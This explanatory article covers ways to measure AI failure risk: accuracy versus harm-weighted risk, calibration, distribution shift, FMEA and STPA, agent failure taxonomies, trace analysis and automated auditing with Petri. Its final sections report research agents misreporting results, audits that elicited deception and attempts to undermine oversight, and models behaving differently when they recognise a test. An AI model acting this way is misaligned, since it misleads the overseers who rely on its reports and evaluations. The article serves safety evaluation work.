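# Measuring the Risk of AI Failure: Failure Modes, Unfamiliar Inputs and Degradation After Deployment

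## What does it mean to measure the risk that an AI system fails?

Measuring the risk of AI failure means estimating how often a system built with machine learning fails to do what it is meant to do, and how much harm follows when it does. Most of the methods come from reliability engineering and risk analysis, developed for machines whose breakdowns can kill. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, lists nuclear power plants among the first systems whose risks were analyzed numerically in detail. In aviation, the US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

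AI developers more often publish accuracy, the share of test cases a system gets right. Accuracy is useful for comparing what systems can do, but it is a poor guide to risk because it weights all errors equally. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps. A harmless formatting error and the deletion of a user's files each count as one failed task. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish an agent that always fails on the same few tasks from one that fails equally often but at random, though users can work around the first agent's failures. The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, while a combined score for consistency, robustness and the quality of the models' confidence estimates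 improved only a little.

A better claim would contain the three parts of the "reliability triangle" in Pan, Hong and Xie's *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026): a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. The definition has to cover unacceptable conduct as well as wrong results, so an agent that finishes its task through an unauthorised action has failed, while one that hands a case to a person because its evidence is too thin has succeeded. Operating conditions are the users, inputs, tools and surroundings for which the claim is meant to hold. The evidence comes from tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and it is no longer valid once the conditions change materially. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic-sign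 detector built for European roads. A Chinese sign lies outside its operating conditions, so no amount of European test data can support a safety claim about it.

Two hypothetical systems illustrate the arithmetic. The first is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It processes 1,000 chest X-rays a day in a hospital, 50 of which show pneumonia. The second is a language model assistant that answers a million requests a day.

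### Risk, severity and exposure

The usual formula multiplies the chance of a failure by the harm to expect if one happens:

risk ≈ P(failure) × E[severity | failure]

P is a probability, E is an average, and the vertical bar means "given that". Pan and colleagues use this product for violations of a safety rule, and Rabanser and colleagues trace it to a 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick.

Suppose the assistant handles a million requests a day and fails on 2% of them, or 20,000. Of these failures, 19,990 are formatting slips, each causing 1 unit of harm, and ten are file deletions, each causing 10,000. The average severity of a failure is then about 6 units, and the risk is 0.12 units per request. Preventing the ten deletions would raise accuracy only from 98% to 98.001%, but it would remove about five-sixths of the risk.

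That result depends heavily on the severity scale. Rabanser and colleagues weight violations of low, medium and high severity at 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If the slips counted as low and the deletions as high on that scale, the deletions would make up 0.2% of the total harm. Somebody has to decide how many formatting slips are as bad as one lost file, because this can't be determined from test data.

An average also hides extreme losses. Ten deletions a day cause 36.5 million units of harm a year. A single disaster each year could cause the same total, but few operators would be indifferent between the two. For this reason, Paté-Cornell calls the product of probability and consequences a simple but insufficient definition of risk, and prefers the full distribution of losses, which gives the probability that losses exceed each level. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their combined score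 for a similar reason, since good behaviour on 99% of tasks could hide a catastrophe on the rest.

The probability needs a denominator, called exposure, which is the amount of use over which failures are counted, such as scans, requests, miles or task-hours. Without it, comparisons can mislead. Pan and colleagues analysed self-driving cars' disengagements (exits from autonomous mode, which are not crashes) on California's public roads from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo recorded 224 and Zoox 58, so on raw counts Zoox looks nearly four times better. But Waymo's cars had driven roughly 2.7 million miles and Zoox's about 98,000. Waymo therefore had 0.083 disengagements per thousand miles and Zoox 0.593, a rate seven times higher. Even this rate measures danger only indirectly, because it omits hazardous driving in which nobody took over. The problem is worse for AI agents, because public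 collections of incidents seldom record how much use they cover and so cannot yield a rate.

### How a classifier reaches a decision

To build the X-ray classifier, engineers collect scans and label each one with the answer they will treat as correct when checking predictions. They then split the scans into three sets, using the training set to set the model's weights, the validation set to monitor progress during training, and the test set only at the end. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) warn in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that engineers who keep returning to the test set while adjusting the model get results that overstate its performance. The labels can also be wrong because, as Valdenegro-Toro (2026) points out in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, people make most of them, and people make mistakes and face ambiguous cases.

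A trained network turns the pixels of a scan into internal features, a list of numbers that summarise the image. In the two chest X-ray networks that Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, studied, the list has 1,024 entries. A final layer combines the features into logits, raw scores with no fixed range. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

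confidence in class *i* = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*)

where *zᵢ* is the logit for class *i*. With a logit of 2 for "pneumonia" and 0 for "no pneumonia", the confidence in pneumonia is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or 88%. Last comes a threshold, the confidence above which the system raises an alarm.

The true positive rate is the share of diseased scans that trigger an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of healthy scans that do. Two hypothetical versions of the classifier each make 40 errors a day. For illustration, a missed pneumonia causes 100 units of harm, and a false alarm, which means a needless second look, causes 1.

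| Per day (1,000 scans) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pneumonia, of 50 | 30 | 5 |
| False alarms, of 950 | 10 | 35 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 96% |
| True positive rate | 40% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 1.1% | 3.7% |
| Units of harm | 3,010 | 535 |

Models A and B are equally accurate, but the harm from their errors differs more than fivefold. The exact ratio depends on the invented harm values, but B carries less risk on any scale that makes a miss worse than a false alarm, because A has 25 more misses and 25 fewer false alarms. A program that answered "no pneumonia" to every scan would be 95% accurate and miss every case.

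A and B could even be the same network with two different thresholds. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but also flags more healthy patients, so engineers also want a measure that does not depend on the threshold. They commonly use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a random diseased scan gets a higher score than a random healthy one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. One day's 50 diseased and 950 healthy scans form 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.95 means that the classifier puts 45,125 of them in the right order. If A and B are the same network, they have the same AUROC, so AUROC, like accuracy, does not show the difference in harm between them.

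AUROC also doesn't measure calibration. If a model is calibrated, 80% of the scans to which it gives an 80% chance of pneumonia will turn out to have it. A model that gives every scan a 5% chance of pneumonia is perfectly calibrated in this hospital but useless for picking out patients. Halving every confidence score leaves the AUROC unchanged but makes a calibrated model's scores far too low. Rabanser and colleagues found a less extreme difference between the two properties in language-model agents. On GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, calibration had generally improved in recent models, but how well their confidence scores separated successes from failures had not noticeably improved and in some models had got worse. An operator who wants the assistant to pass doubtful requests to a person needs its confidence scores to be calibrated and to separate successes from failures.

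### Four ways the data can change

All of these figures come from test scans, so they apply to next month's patients only if next month's scans resemble the test scans, and often they do not. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu et al., 2026) defines several kinds of shift according to which probabilities change. In its notation, *X* is the input (the scan) and *Y* is the label (the diagnosis).

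In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(*X*), changes, but the right answer for any given input, P(*Y* | *X*), stays the same. The standard hospital example is a new scanner with a different contrast. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained pneumonia classifiers on images from one manufacturer's scanner and tested them on another's. They matched the two groups of patients for age and for the share with pneumonia, so that those differences could not explain the result. Performance dropped substantially in one direction, but rose when the training and test scanners were swapped. A shift is therefore a reason to check a model, but it does not prove that the model has got worse.

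Label shift is a change in how common each class is, P(*Y*), while the appearance of each class, P(*X* | *Y*), stays the same. In a bad winter, for example, 150 of the 1,000 daily scans might show pneumonia instead of the usual 50. Model B would still catch 90% of the diseased scans and flag 3.7% of the healthy ones, so it would miss 15 patients a day and raise about 31 false alarms. Accuracy would fall from 96% to 95.4%, which few people would notice on a chart, but the daily harm would rise from 535 units to about 1,530.

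Concept shift is a change in the right answer for the same input, so P(*Y* | *X*) differs. For example, if a hospital adopts stricter diagnostic criteria, a faint shadow that counted as pneumonia last year may no longer count. Castro and colleagues call the medical version annotation shift and give the example of centres that use different grading scales, or that have trainees instead of senior radiologists assign the labels. The images need not change, so inspecting them alone will not reveal the shift. Without assumptions about what caused it, Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy except recalibrating the labels or redoing some of them.

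The last kind, semantic shift, occurs when an input belongs to a class that was absent from training, such as a COVID-19 scan given to a classifier built in 2018. A softmax over "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" divides 100% of the probability between those two classes whatever the scan shows, possibly with high confidence in one of them. Other designs handle new classes better. *HarMoE* (2026) describes a chest X-ray model that also uses a text encoder and reached an AUROC of 0.916 on a COVID-19 collection with disease categories that were absent from its training data.

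Authors do not agree on these names. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, uses "semantic shift" for a changed relation between input and label, which Abdelsamea and colleagues call concept shift. Different kinds of shift can also occur together. In Stammel and colleagues' data, before matching, 6.1% of the images in one scanner group showed pneumonia, compared with 2.0% in the other, so a hospital that made a similar change of scanners would face both covariate and label shift. The right correction depends on which shift has occurred. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) notes that a light adjustment of the confidence scores often corrects for a change in how common a disease is. The same adjustment can badly damage calibration when the real cause is a new scanner, and the two causes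 can look alike in the model's outputs.

### What engineers try to find out

Before release, engineers list the system's failure modes, the distinct ways it can fail to do what it is meant to do, and estimate how probable and how severe each one is. Once the system is running, they want to know whether each new input, such as a scan or a request, is unfamiliar. An input from a different source or population than the training data is out-of-distribution (OOD), and a system that recognises one can pass it to a person. Over weeks and months, engineers also look for degradation, a fall in the deployed system's performance from any cause. One common cause is drift, which is distribution shift that develops over time.

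Data can look unfamiliar to an AI system without the system's performance getting worse, so the two need to be measured separately. Badea and colleagues tested this by altering the 1,024 internal features of their two networks in directions that the final layer cancels out. A monitor applied to a compressed version of the features raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor applied to the logits raised none. The first monitor had detected a real change in the features, but every diagnosis stayed the same.

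## How are possible failures listed before a system is used?

Engineers usually list failures in advance with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a table of the ways a system could fail, with their causes, effects, ratings and controls. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to MIL-P-1629, a procedure the US armed forces issued in 1949. NASA, carmakers and hospitals later adopted it, and radiotherapy centres now apply it to AI software that plans treatments.

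### Filling in the table

The analysis covers the whole process around a model. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) works through a hospital imaging process in which the machine learning system is one step between the scanner and the physician. A team from several professions maps the steps and writes down what each one should do. The X-ray classifier's main function is to flag scans that show pneumonia. One of its failure modes is giving such a scan a confidence below the threshold. For each failure mode, the team records the possible causes, the effect on the patient, and the current controls that would prevent the failure or catch it in time.

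The team then gives each row three ratings from 1 to 10. Mercolli and colleagues use scales from a radiotherapy report by the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. Occurrence runs from failures in under 0.01% of cases to failures in over 5%, and severity from no effect to catastrophic. Detection measures how hard the failure is to notice, so a high rating is bad: at 1, fewer than one failure in 10,000 would go unnoticed, and at 10, more than one in five would. The product of the three is the risk priority number (RPN), which lies between 1 and 1,000:

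RPN = occurrence × severity × detection

The table below shows three possible rows for Model B, the version of the classifier that each day misses 5 of 50 pneumonias and raises 35 false alarms. The ratings are invented, though the first two occurrence ratings are based on failures in 0.5% and 3.5% of scans.

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Current control | Occurrence | Severity | Detection | RPN |
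|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased scan scored below the threshold | Faint shadow | Treatment starts late | Radiologist rereads 10% of unflagged scans | 6 | 8 | 10 | 480 |
| Healthy scan scored above the threshold | Old scar resembles pneumonia | Needless second look | Radiologist reads every flagged scan | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| Most diseased scans scored too low | New scanner with different contrast | Many patients treated late at once | Accuracy check every three months | 2 | 9 | 7 | 126 |

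The missed pneumonia has the highest number, partly because nobody rereads 90% of the unflagged scans. The team would look for a better control for that failure, add it, and rate the row again.

In Mercolli and colleagues' example, a model marks tumours on a scan and a physician interprets the result. The failure with the highest RPN, 240, is a wrong prediction from a model that is sensitive to small changes in its input. They rated it 3 for occurrence, 8 for severity and 10 for detection. A hardware failure had an RPN of 5. The detection rating is high because they left existing checks out of the first round, to avoid bias, and assumed that nobody would notice a tumour the model had missed. They would lower it in the next round, because a physician reviews the scan before anyone decides on treatment. Lowering it to 2, for instance, would reduce the RPN to 48 without any change to the model.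 Mercolli and colleagues warn that their ratings are only illustrative, and they question whether multiplying them is meaningful.

### Why the risk priority number misleads

The ratings are ranks, like places in a race, which show the order of the runners but not the gaps between them. Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that multiplication has no defined meaning on such a scale, because a severity of 8 is not twice a severity of 4.

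This makes a large difference for Model B. In the invented units used earlier, a missed pneumonia is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, but its severity rating is only four times as high. Model B's misses cause 500 units of harm a day and its false alarms cause 35, a ratio of about 14 to 1. Multiplying the occurrence and severity ratings gives 48 for misses and 18 for false alarms, a ratio of less than 3 to 1.

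Very different failures can also get the same RPN. Suppose the imaging software often prints an outdated phone number on its reports and nobody notices. With a severity of 3, an occurrence of 8 and a detection rating of 10, this fault scores 240, the same as the model error that could lead to the wrong cancer treatment. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, note that the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different RPNs. A small disagreement over a rating can also change the RPN much more in one row than in another. Raising severity by one point adds 64 if the other two ratings are both 8, but only 24 if they are 3 and 8.

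Ranks can even put two risks in the wrong order. Krisper repeats an example that uses a US military risk matrix, a grid that combines a frequency category with a severity category. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. The matrix ranks the 10-pound leak higher, although the one-ounce leak loses 52.5 pounds a week.

Krisper also objects to the detection rating, arguing that a hazard is no less severe because somebody can detect it. This objection holds when detection comes too late to prevent the harm. But if a radiologist corrects a wrong reading before anyone acts on it, fewer patients are harmed, and a risk estimate should account for this.

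One common remedy is to rank failure modes by severity first. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, tried this on 36 failure modes in a British hospital's lung radiotherapy service, using occurrence and then detection only to break ties. Coaching a patient's breathing when it wasn't needed had the highest RPN, 400, but a severity of 5, so it dropped out of the top ten. Treating the wrong patient, which had a severity of 10 but an RPN of only 40, moved into the top ten. Only four failure modes were in the top ten of both rankings. Severity-first ranking avoids multiplying the scores, but a failure rated 10 that happens once a century will outrank one rated 9 that happens every week.

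Other analysts keep the RPN but use it mainly to compare controls. In *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026) had experts score 44 failure modes in proton therapy, a form of radiotherapy, first with no patient-specific checks and then with each of three kinds of check. Checks based on the machine's log files cut the risk score for the whole process by 40.3%, physical measurements cut it by 34.7%, and an independent calculation of the dose cut it by 8.5%. Emert and colleagues call the method "semi-quantitative, not probabilistic", and they recommend combining the checks because each covers different failures. The percentages still come from multiplied ranks. The record of which check catches which failure is more useful, and it does not depend on those numbers.

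### How far teams agree, and what they leave out

In 2009, two teams at two hospitals in the same English NHS trust separately analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. They described the same main steps and each listed 50 failures, but only 17 failures appeared on both lists. Their risk priority numbers (RPNs) also differed so much that the two teams would have fixed different failures first.

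Shebl and colleagues compared the two teams' lists with three years of the trust's incident reports. Nine of the 22 relevant incidents were of kinds that neither team had listed. Seven of those nine were omitted doses, the failure that staff reported most often, so even a careful team can overlook a common failure. The teams expected most of the failures to recur at least once a month, but the staff who reported similar incidents expected most of them to recur about once a year. The comparison doesn't establish which estimate was more accurate, because there were so few incidents and staff were unlikely to report every mistake.

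Gilmore and Rowbottom found similar problems at their hospital. When team members separately scored 34 initial failure modes, they differed by more than five points on at least one rating for half of the failure modes, and had to settle the final ratings in a meeting. Of 38 incidents that staff reported over two years, 13 did not match any failure mode on the list. Those reports let the hospital add four new rows. A team analysing a new AI system often has no such reports, and Younus and colleagues warn that FMEA becomes speculative without them.

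### Harm without a broken part

An FMEA usually starts from one step or component and traces the effects of its failure, so it can miss harm that arises from how parts interact. Analysts using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, start from the harm they want to prevent and work backward. They model the system as a set of controllers that act on a process and receive feedback from it. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes STPA's four steps for systems that contain AI.

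Suppose the hospital uses Model B to decide which scans radiologists read first, and the radiologists have time for 100 flagged scans a day. Model B normally flags 80 a day, 45 of which show pneumonia. In the bad winter described earlier, with 150 pneumonia cases a day, it flags about 166.

1. **Losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome to prevent, here a patient getting worse because treatment started late. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss in bad conditions, such as a flagged scan waiting more than a day. Turning the hazard around gives a safety constraint: a radiologist must read every flagged scan within a day.
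2. **Control structure.** The analysts draw who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. The department's manager assigns radiologists to the queue. Her only feedback is a weekly report on the classifier's accuracy, which leaves out the length of the queue.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** A controller can fail to take a needed action, take it when it is not needed, take it at the wrong time, or keep it up for the wrong length of time. The manager might never assign a second radiologist, assign one in a quiet week when another department needs him, wait until the backlog is large, or withdraw him before it is gone.
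4. **Loss scenarios.** The analysts work out why each unsafe action might happen. In the bad winter the queue grows by 66 scans a day, and after five days 330 are waiting, more than three days' work. The accuracy report barely changes, so the manager has no reason to act.

The software and the people in this example all work as they should. The classifier catches its usual share of pneumonias, the software sorts the queue correctly, the radiologists read at their usual speed, and the manager responds sensibly to the report she gets. The remedy is to show her the length of the queue and agree in advance when a second radiologist starts work. Pan and colleagues give a similar, shorter example, in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, its language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it.

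The third step of STPA makes analysts consider lateness for every action. A thorough FMEA team might well add a row for flagged scans read late, but a list of ways the classifier can fail doesn't prompt them to. In Gilmore and Rowbottom's hospital, nine of the 13 incidents missing from the FMEA were delays or problems with appointment times. They did not carry out an STPA, so nobody knows whether it would have found those nine. Barrett and colleagues expect timing to be especially troublesome when an AI system acts faster than the people controlling it.

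They also say that no hazard analysis, including STPA, can guarantee a complete list, and they did not compare STPA with other methods. STPA produces scenarios and constraints, but it doesn't estimate how likely a loss scenario is, and some of the constraints are hard to check. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to advanced AI, and one of its constraints requires safeguards and oversight to match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. Checking that constraint would require measuring those capabilities and testing the safeguards against them.

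### Lists for agents

Pan and colleagues sort AI failures into four levels, which cover an agent's actions as well as its answers. The table applies these levels to the assistant from the earlier example, which is now tidying a user's files.

| Level | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The model, its data or its software produces a wrong result | The model mistakes a signed contract for a duplicate |
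| Operational loop | The agent skips a check, chooses the wrong tool or fails to stop | It deletes the contract without checking for a backup |
| Conduct | The agent's action breaks a rule or exceeds its authority | It deletes files in a folder that the user told it to leave alone |
| Network and governance | Agents lose information between them, or their organisation oversees them badly | One agent's summary omits the instruction to keep contracts |

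A single incident can involve several levels. Distinguishing the middle two is useful because an agent can run every required check and still do something nobody authorised.

Pan and colleagues then list 12 failure modes in what they call an AI-FMEA, with the level, typical causes, warning signs and controls for each. For unsafe actions, the causes include ambiguous instructions and excessive permissions. The warning signs include an attempt to delete something, and the controls include asking for confirmation and being able to undo the action. The table has no ratings for occurrence, severity or detection, and therefore no RPNs. A team could use it to look for missing controls but would have to find its own evidence of how often each failure happens. The team would also need to be careful about counting a second agent as a control, because it may miss the first agent's errors. Pan and colleagues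 cite experiments in which agents running on the same model often failed together.

Microsoft used FMEA to produce a broader list in April 2025. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, sets out 27 categories of failure. Ten, such as agent impersonation and organisational knowledge loss, are new with agents. The other 17, such as hallucinations and incorrect permissions, also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents. The taxonomy also separates security failures, which compromise the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, from safety failures, which typically harm users or society. According to Microsoft, its red team, which looks for weaknesses by trying to make systems fail, began with failures it had found in the company's own agents. Colleagues across the company then refined the list, and the team interviewed outside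 developers.

In June 2026, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* added seven categories:

- agentic supply chain compromise
- goal hijacking
- inter-agent trust escalation
- computer use agent visual attack
- session context contamination
- MCP / plugin abuse (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect models to outside tools)
- capability / architecture disclosure

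A year of testing deployed agents had confirmed some predictions, contradicted others and revealed failures the red team had not anticipated. Some gaps arose because the technology had changed. For example, agents that operate a computer through its screen had moved from research into everyday products. Even a list that a large company made with outside help needed substantial additions after about a year, which is a good reason to check such lists against taxonomies built from observed failures.

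### FMEAs drafted by language models

Gilmore and Rowbottom's analysis took about 30 hours of staff time for 36 failure modes, and they cite another that took 258 hours for 409. Language models could do some of this work. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) tested them on the Radiation Planning Assistant, software that plans cancer treatments automatically. Experts had already analysed it twice, listing 68 failure modes for one type of treatment and later 290 for the wider process.

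Medical physicists, engineers and software developers prompted four models, including ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to look for failure modes that earlier analyses had not listed. The models produced 190 candidates. The team discarded 44 as irrelevant or meaningless and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 new ones. Most of these were minor, and the experts gave them an average risk priority number (RPN) of 36. Only three exceeded 125, the threshold for high risk in an earlier study.

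All three concerned unclear responsibility among staff. The highest, with an RPN of 360, was staff skipping a quality check because they assume the software or a colleague has already done it. This is a problem for any FMEA that, like Mercolli and colleagues', lowers a detection rating because a person reviews the model's output. The lower rating is justified only if the person does the review. Two groups of hospital users in South Africa found the risk plausible but said their own procedures made it unlikely.

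The study shows that people using language models can add to an expert list of possible failures. It doesn't show how much the models contributed, because the participants guided them with repeated prompts and no comparison group searched again without the models.

The models' ratings were much less useful than their ideas. Their average severity rating was 7.3, compared with the experts' 4.1, and their average detection rating was 5.4, compared with 2.8. Their average RPN was therefore 110 instead of 36. Part of that gap may come from the study's method, because the researchers kept the higher RPN when models gave the same failure different ones. But *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) found that other engineering documents written by language models could also contain unsupported estimates, even when their wording closely resembled that of experts' documents.

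Other tools give language models more of the work. In *Chat-of-Thought* (2025), several agents with different roles discuss and draft FMEA tables for industrial equipment, and experts then review the tables. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using language models for the repetitive parts of STPA, which generates many linked documents even for a small system.

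Such a tool can itself fail, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to one. The hazards it identifies include an unlogged model call, two documents silently attributed to different versions of the model, and a report sent out with unresolved errors. An expert who checks only the finished table could easily miss all of these.

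## How are failure modes found in a system's actual behaviour?

An FMEA is limited by what the team can imagine, and the two hospital teams described earlier both overlooked the failure that staff reported most often. Engineers can find some of the missed failures by studying the system's past behaviour or by testing it to elicit more.

### Groups of errors in a classifier

A classifier can be accurate overall and still do badly on one kind of input. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes models that detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on the X-ray. The models relied on the tube, so they made frequent errors on patients without one, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal.

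Researchers call a group of inputs with a shared attribute a slice. Suppose Model B misses 100 of 1,000 pneumonia scans in a test. Forty of the scans come from a portable machine, and Model B misses 16 of those (40%) but only 84 of the other 960 (8.75%). An engineer who knew which scans came from the portable machine could find this difference with a spreadsheet. Slice discovery uses software to search the images for the relevant attribute when nobody has recorded it.

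Earlier methods often grouped inputs by the classifier's own internal features. Domino uses a second network, trained on images with matching text, which turns both scans and phrases into comparable lists of numbers. It then assigns the scans to groups by maximising

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(*j*) × P(*zᵢ* | *j*) × [P(*yᵢ* | *j*) × P(*ŷᵢ* | *j*)]^γ

where *j* is a group, *zᵢ* is the list of numbers for scan *i*, *yᵢ* is its correct label and *ŷᵢ* is the classifier's prediction. The fit is best when the scans in a group look alike, share a label and get the same prediction, so the missed pneumonias from the portable machine would tend to end up together. A larger γ gives more weight to labels and predictions and less to appearance. To describe a group, Domino averages its members' numbers, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase that best matches what remains.

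Eyuboglu and colleagues needed known slices to test this, so they built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some, they made a subclass rare in the training data. In others, they tied the label to another attribute, as with the chest drains, or mislabelled part of a subclass. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, the phrase it ranked first named the slice correctly in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice. A much cruder method, which only sorts inputs by correct label and prediction, did better than Domino when the label was tied to another attribute.

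An engineer who runs Domino and finds nothing has learned little, because Domino missed nearly two-thirds of the slices that were there. The search can also flag groups that have high error rates only by chance. If a model misses 10% of pneumonias, about 7% of random groups of ten pneumonia scans will include three or more misses and look like weak spots. Engineers can check for this by measuring a group's error rate again on scans that weren't used to find it. Even a real weak spot is useful only if people can understand it and act on it, and Eyuboglu and colleagues left controlled user studies for future work.

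### Reading agents' logs

An agent's trace is a log of its messages, its tool calls and their results. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected traces from seven systems in which several language-model agents work together. Six experts helped to analyse 150 of the traces, and the team grouped the failures into 14 modes in three categories: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of the result.

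The team checked its definitions by having annotators label 15 traces independently. They reached a kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 94% of labels and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.44 / 0.5, or 0.88. A language model then labelled more than 1,600 traces. The most common failure mode was repeating a step the agents had already completed, followed by taking actions that didn't match an agent's stated reasoning, and failing to recognise when to stop.

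A list of failure modes can be incomplete even when people agree on how to apply its labels. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, sorted 1,196 failures from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, and 397 from research papers into 65 types. Of the GitHub failures, 63% belonged to types with no counterpart among Cemri and colleagues' 14 modes, partly because Li and colleagues also counted faults outside the agent, such as an online service that stops responding. Faults in external tools and services made up 26.3% of the GitHub failures but only 2.8% of those in papers, while planning failures made up 0.7% and 8.1% respectively. Neither set of figures shows how common these failures are in use. A programmer can easily report a broken connection but may not notice a bad plan.

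A team therefore has good reason to read its own system's traces. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an early list of failure modes that left out the most common ones in the project's own traces, even though public lists covered related ones. It also notes that the common advice to start with at least 100 traces is an untested convention. AdaMAST, a method from *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), generates a new list from each system's traces. It produced 13 role-specific failure modes for one pipeline of specialised agents and no role-specific ones for a simpler pipeline.

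Traces of failed runs usually contain more than one error, and many errors do no lasting damage. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied debates in which several language models try to agree on an answer. Of 500 debates that ended with the right answer, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were as common in successful debates as in failed ones. The models framed the question wrongly and never corrected it in 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones, the largest difference between the two groups.

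In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) look for the critical step, the earliest failure from which the agent doesn't recover. People took 62.5 hours to annotate 170 failed runs, about 22 minutes per run. To automate this, their software derives rules from the tools' descriptions and the run so far. For example, if an agent tells a customer that 11 T-shirts are available, the software recounts them in the shop's data. A judge model, a language model that assesses another model's output, then uses the list of broken rules and a checklist to choose the critical step.

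| Failed runs | Median steps | Judge model alone | Best version of AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud service incidents | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Web and file tasks | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Traces from earlier studies | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The two right-hand columns show how often each method chose the same step as the human annotators. On the long runs, AgentRx was still wrong more than half the time. In one web task, an agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and based its plan on that file. AgentRx attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the agent much later.

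People also find some of these judgements hard. Three annotators in *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reached a kappa of only 0.62 on the main category of failure, and all three chose the same point in the run 74% of the time. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that judge models disagreed about detailed causes even when given identical inputs. These judgements are hard partly because the final answer can hide what went wrong. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes research agents that claimed results their code did not produce, or methods their logs showed they never ran, which nobody could detect from the finished report alone.

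### Audits by another model

Logs cover only situations that have already occurred. In automated auditing, one language model creates new situations to test another, the target. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released a widely used tool for this, Petri, in October 2025. A person writes a seed instruction, such as a request to test whether the target conceals its mistakes. An auditor model invents a scenario, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target calls. It can also roll back the conversation and try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript.

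In the first release of Petri, its AI test tool, Anthropic applied 111 seed instructions to 14 models and elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight, whistleblowing and cooperation with human misuse. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios. According to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026), the company transferred Petri to an independent nonprofit in May 2026, when version 3.0 came out.

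These results show what a model can do under some conditions, but not how often users would encounter it. The auditor is trying to produce bad behaviour, and if it can roll back a conversation until something goes wrong, the share of audits that end badly is not a failure rate. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a version of Petri without rollbacks, which simplifies measurement because each transcript has only one branch. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that how much bad behaviour an audit finds can also depend on the background material the auditor receives. A model may also recognise the scenario as a test and behave differently. Petri 2.0 includes measures against this, but Anthropic still describes evaluations like Petri as only proxies for misalignment in the real world.

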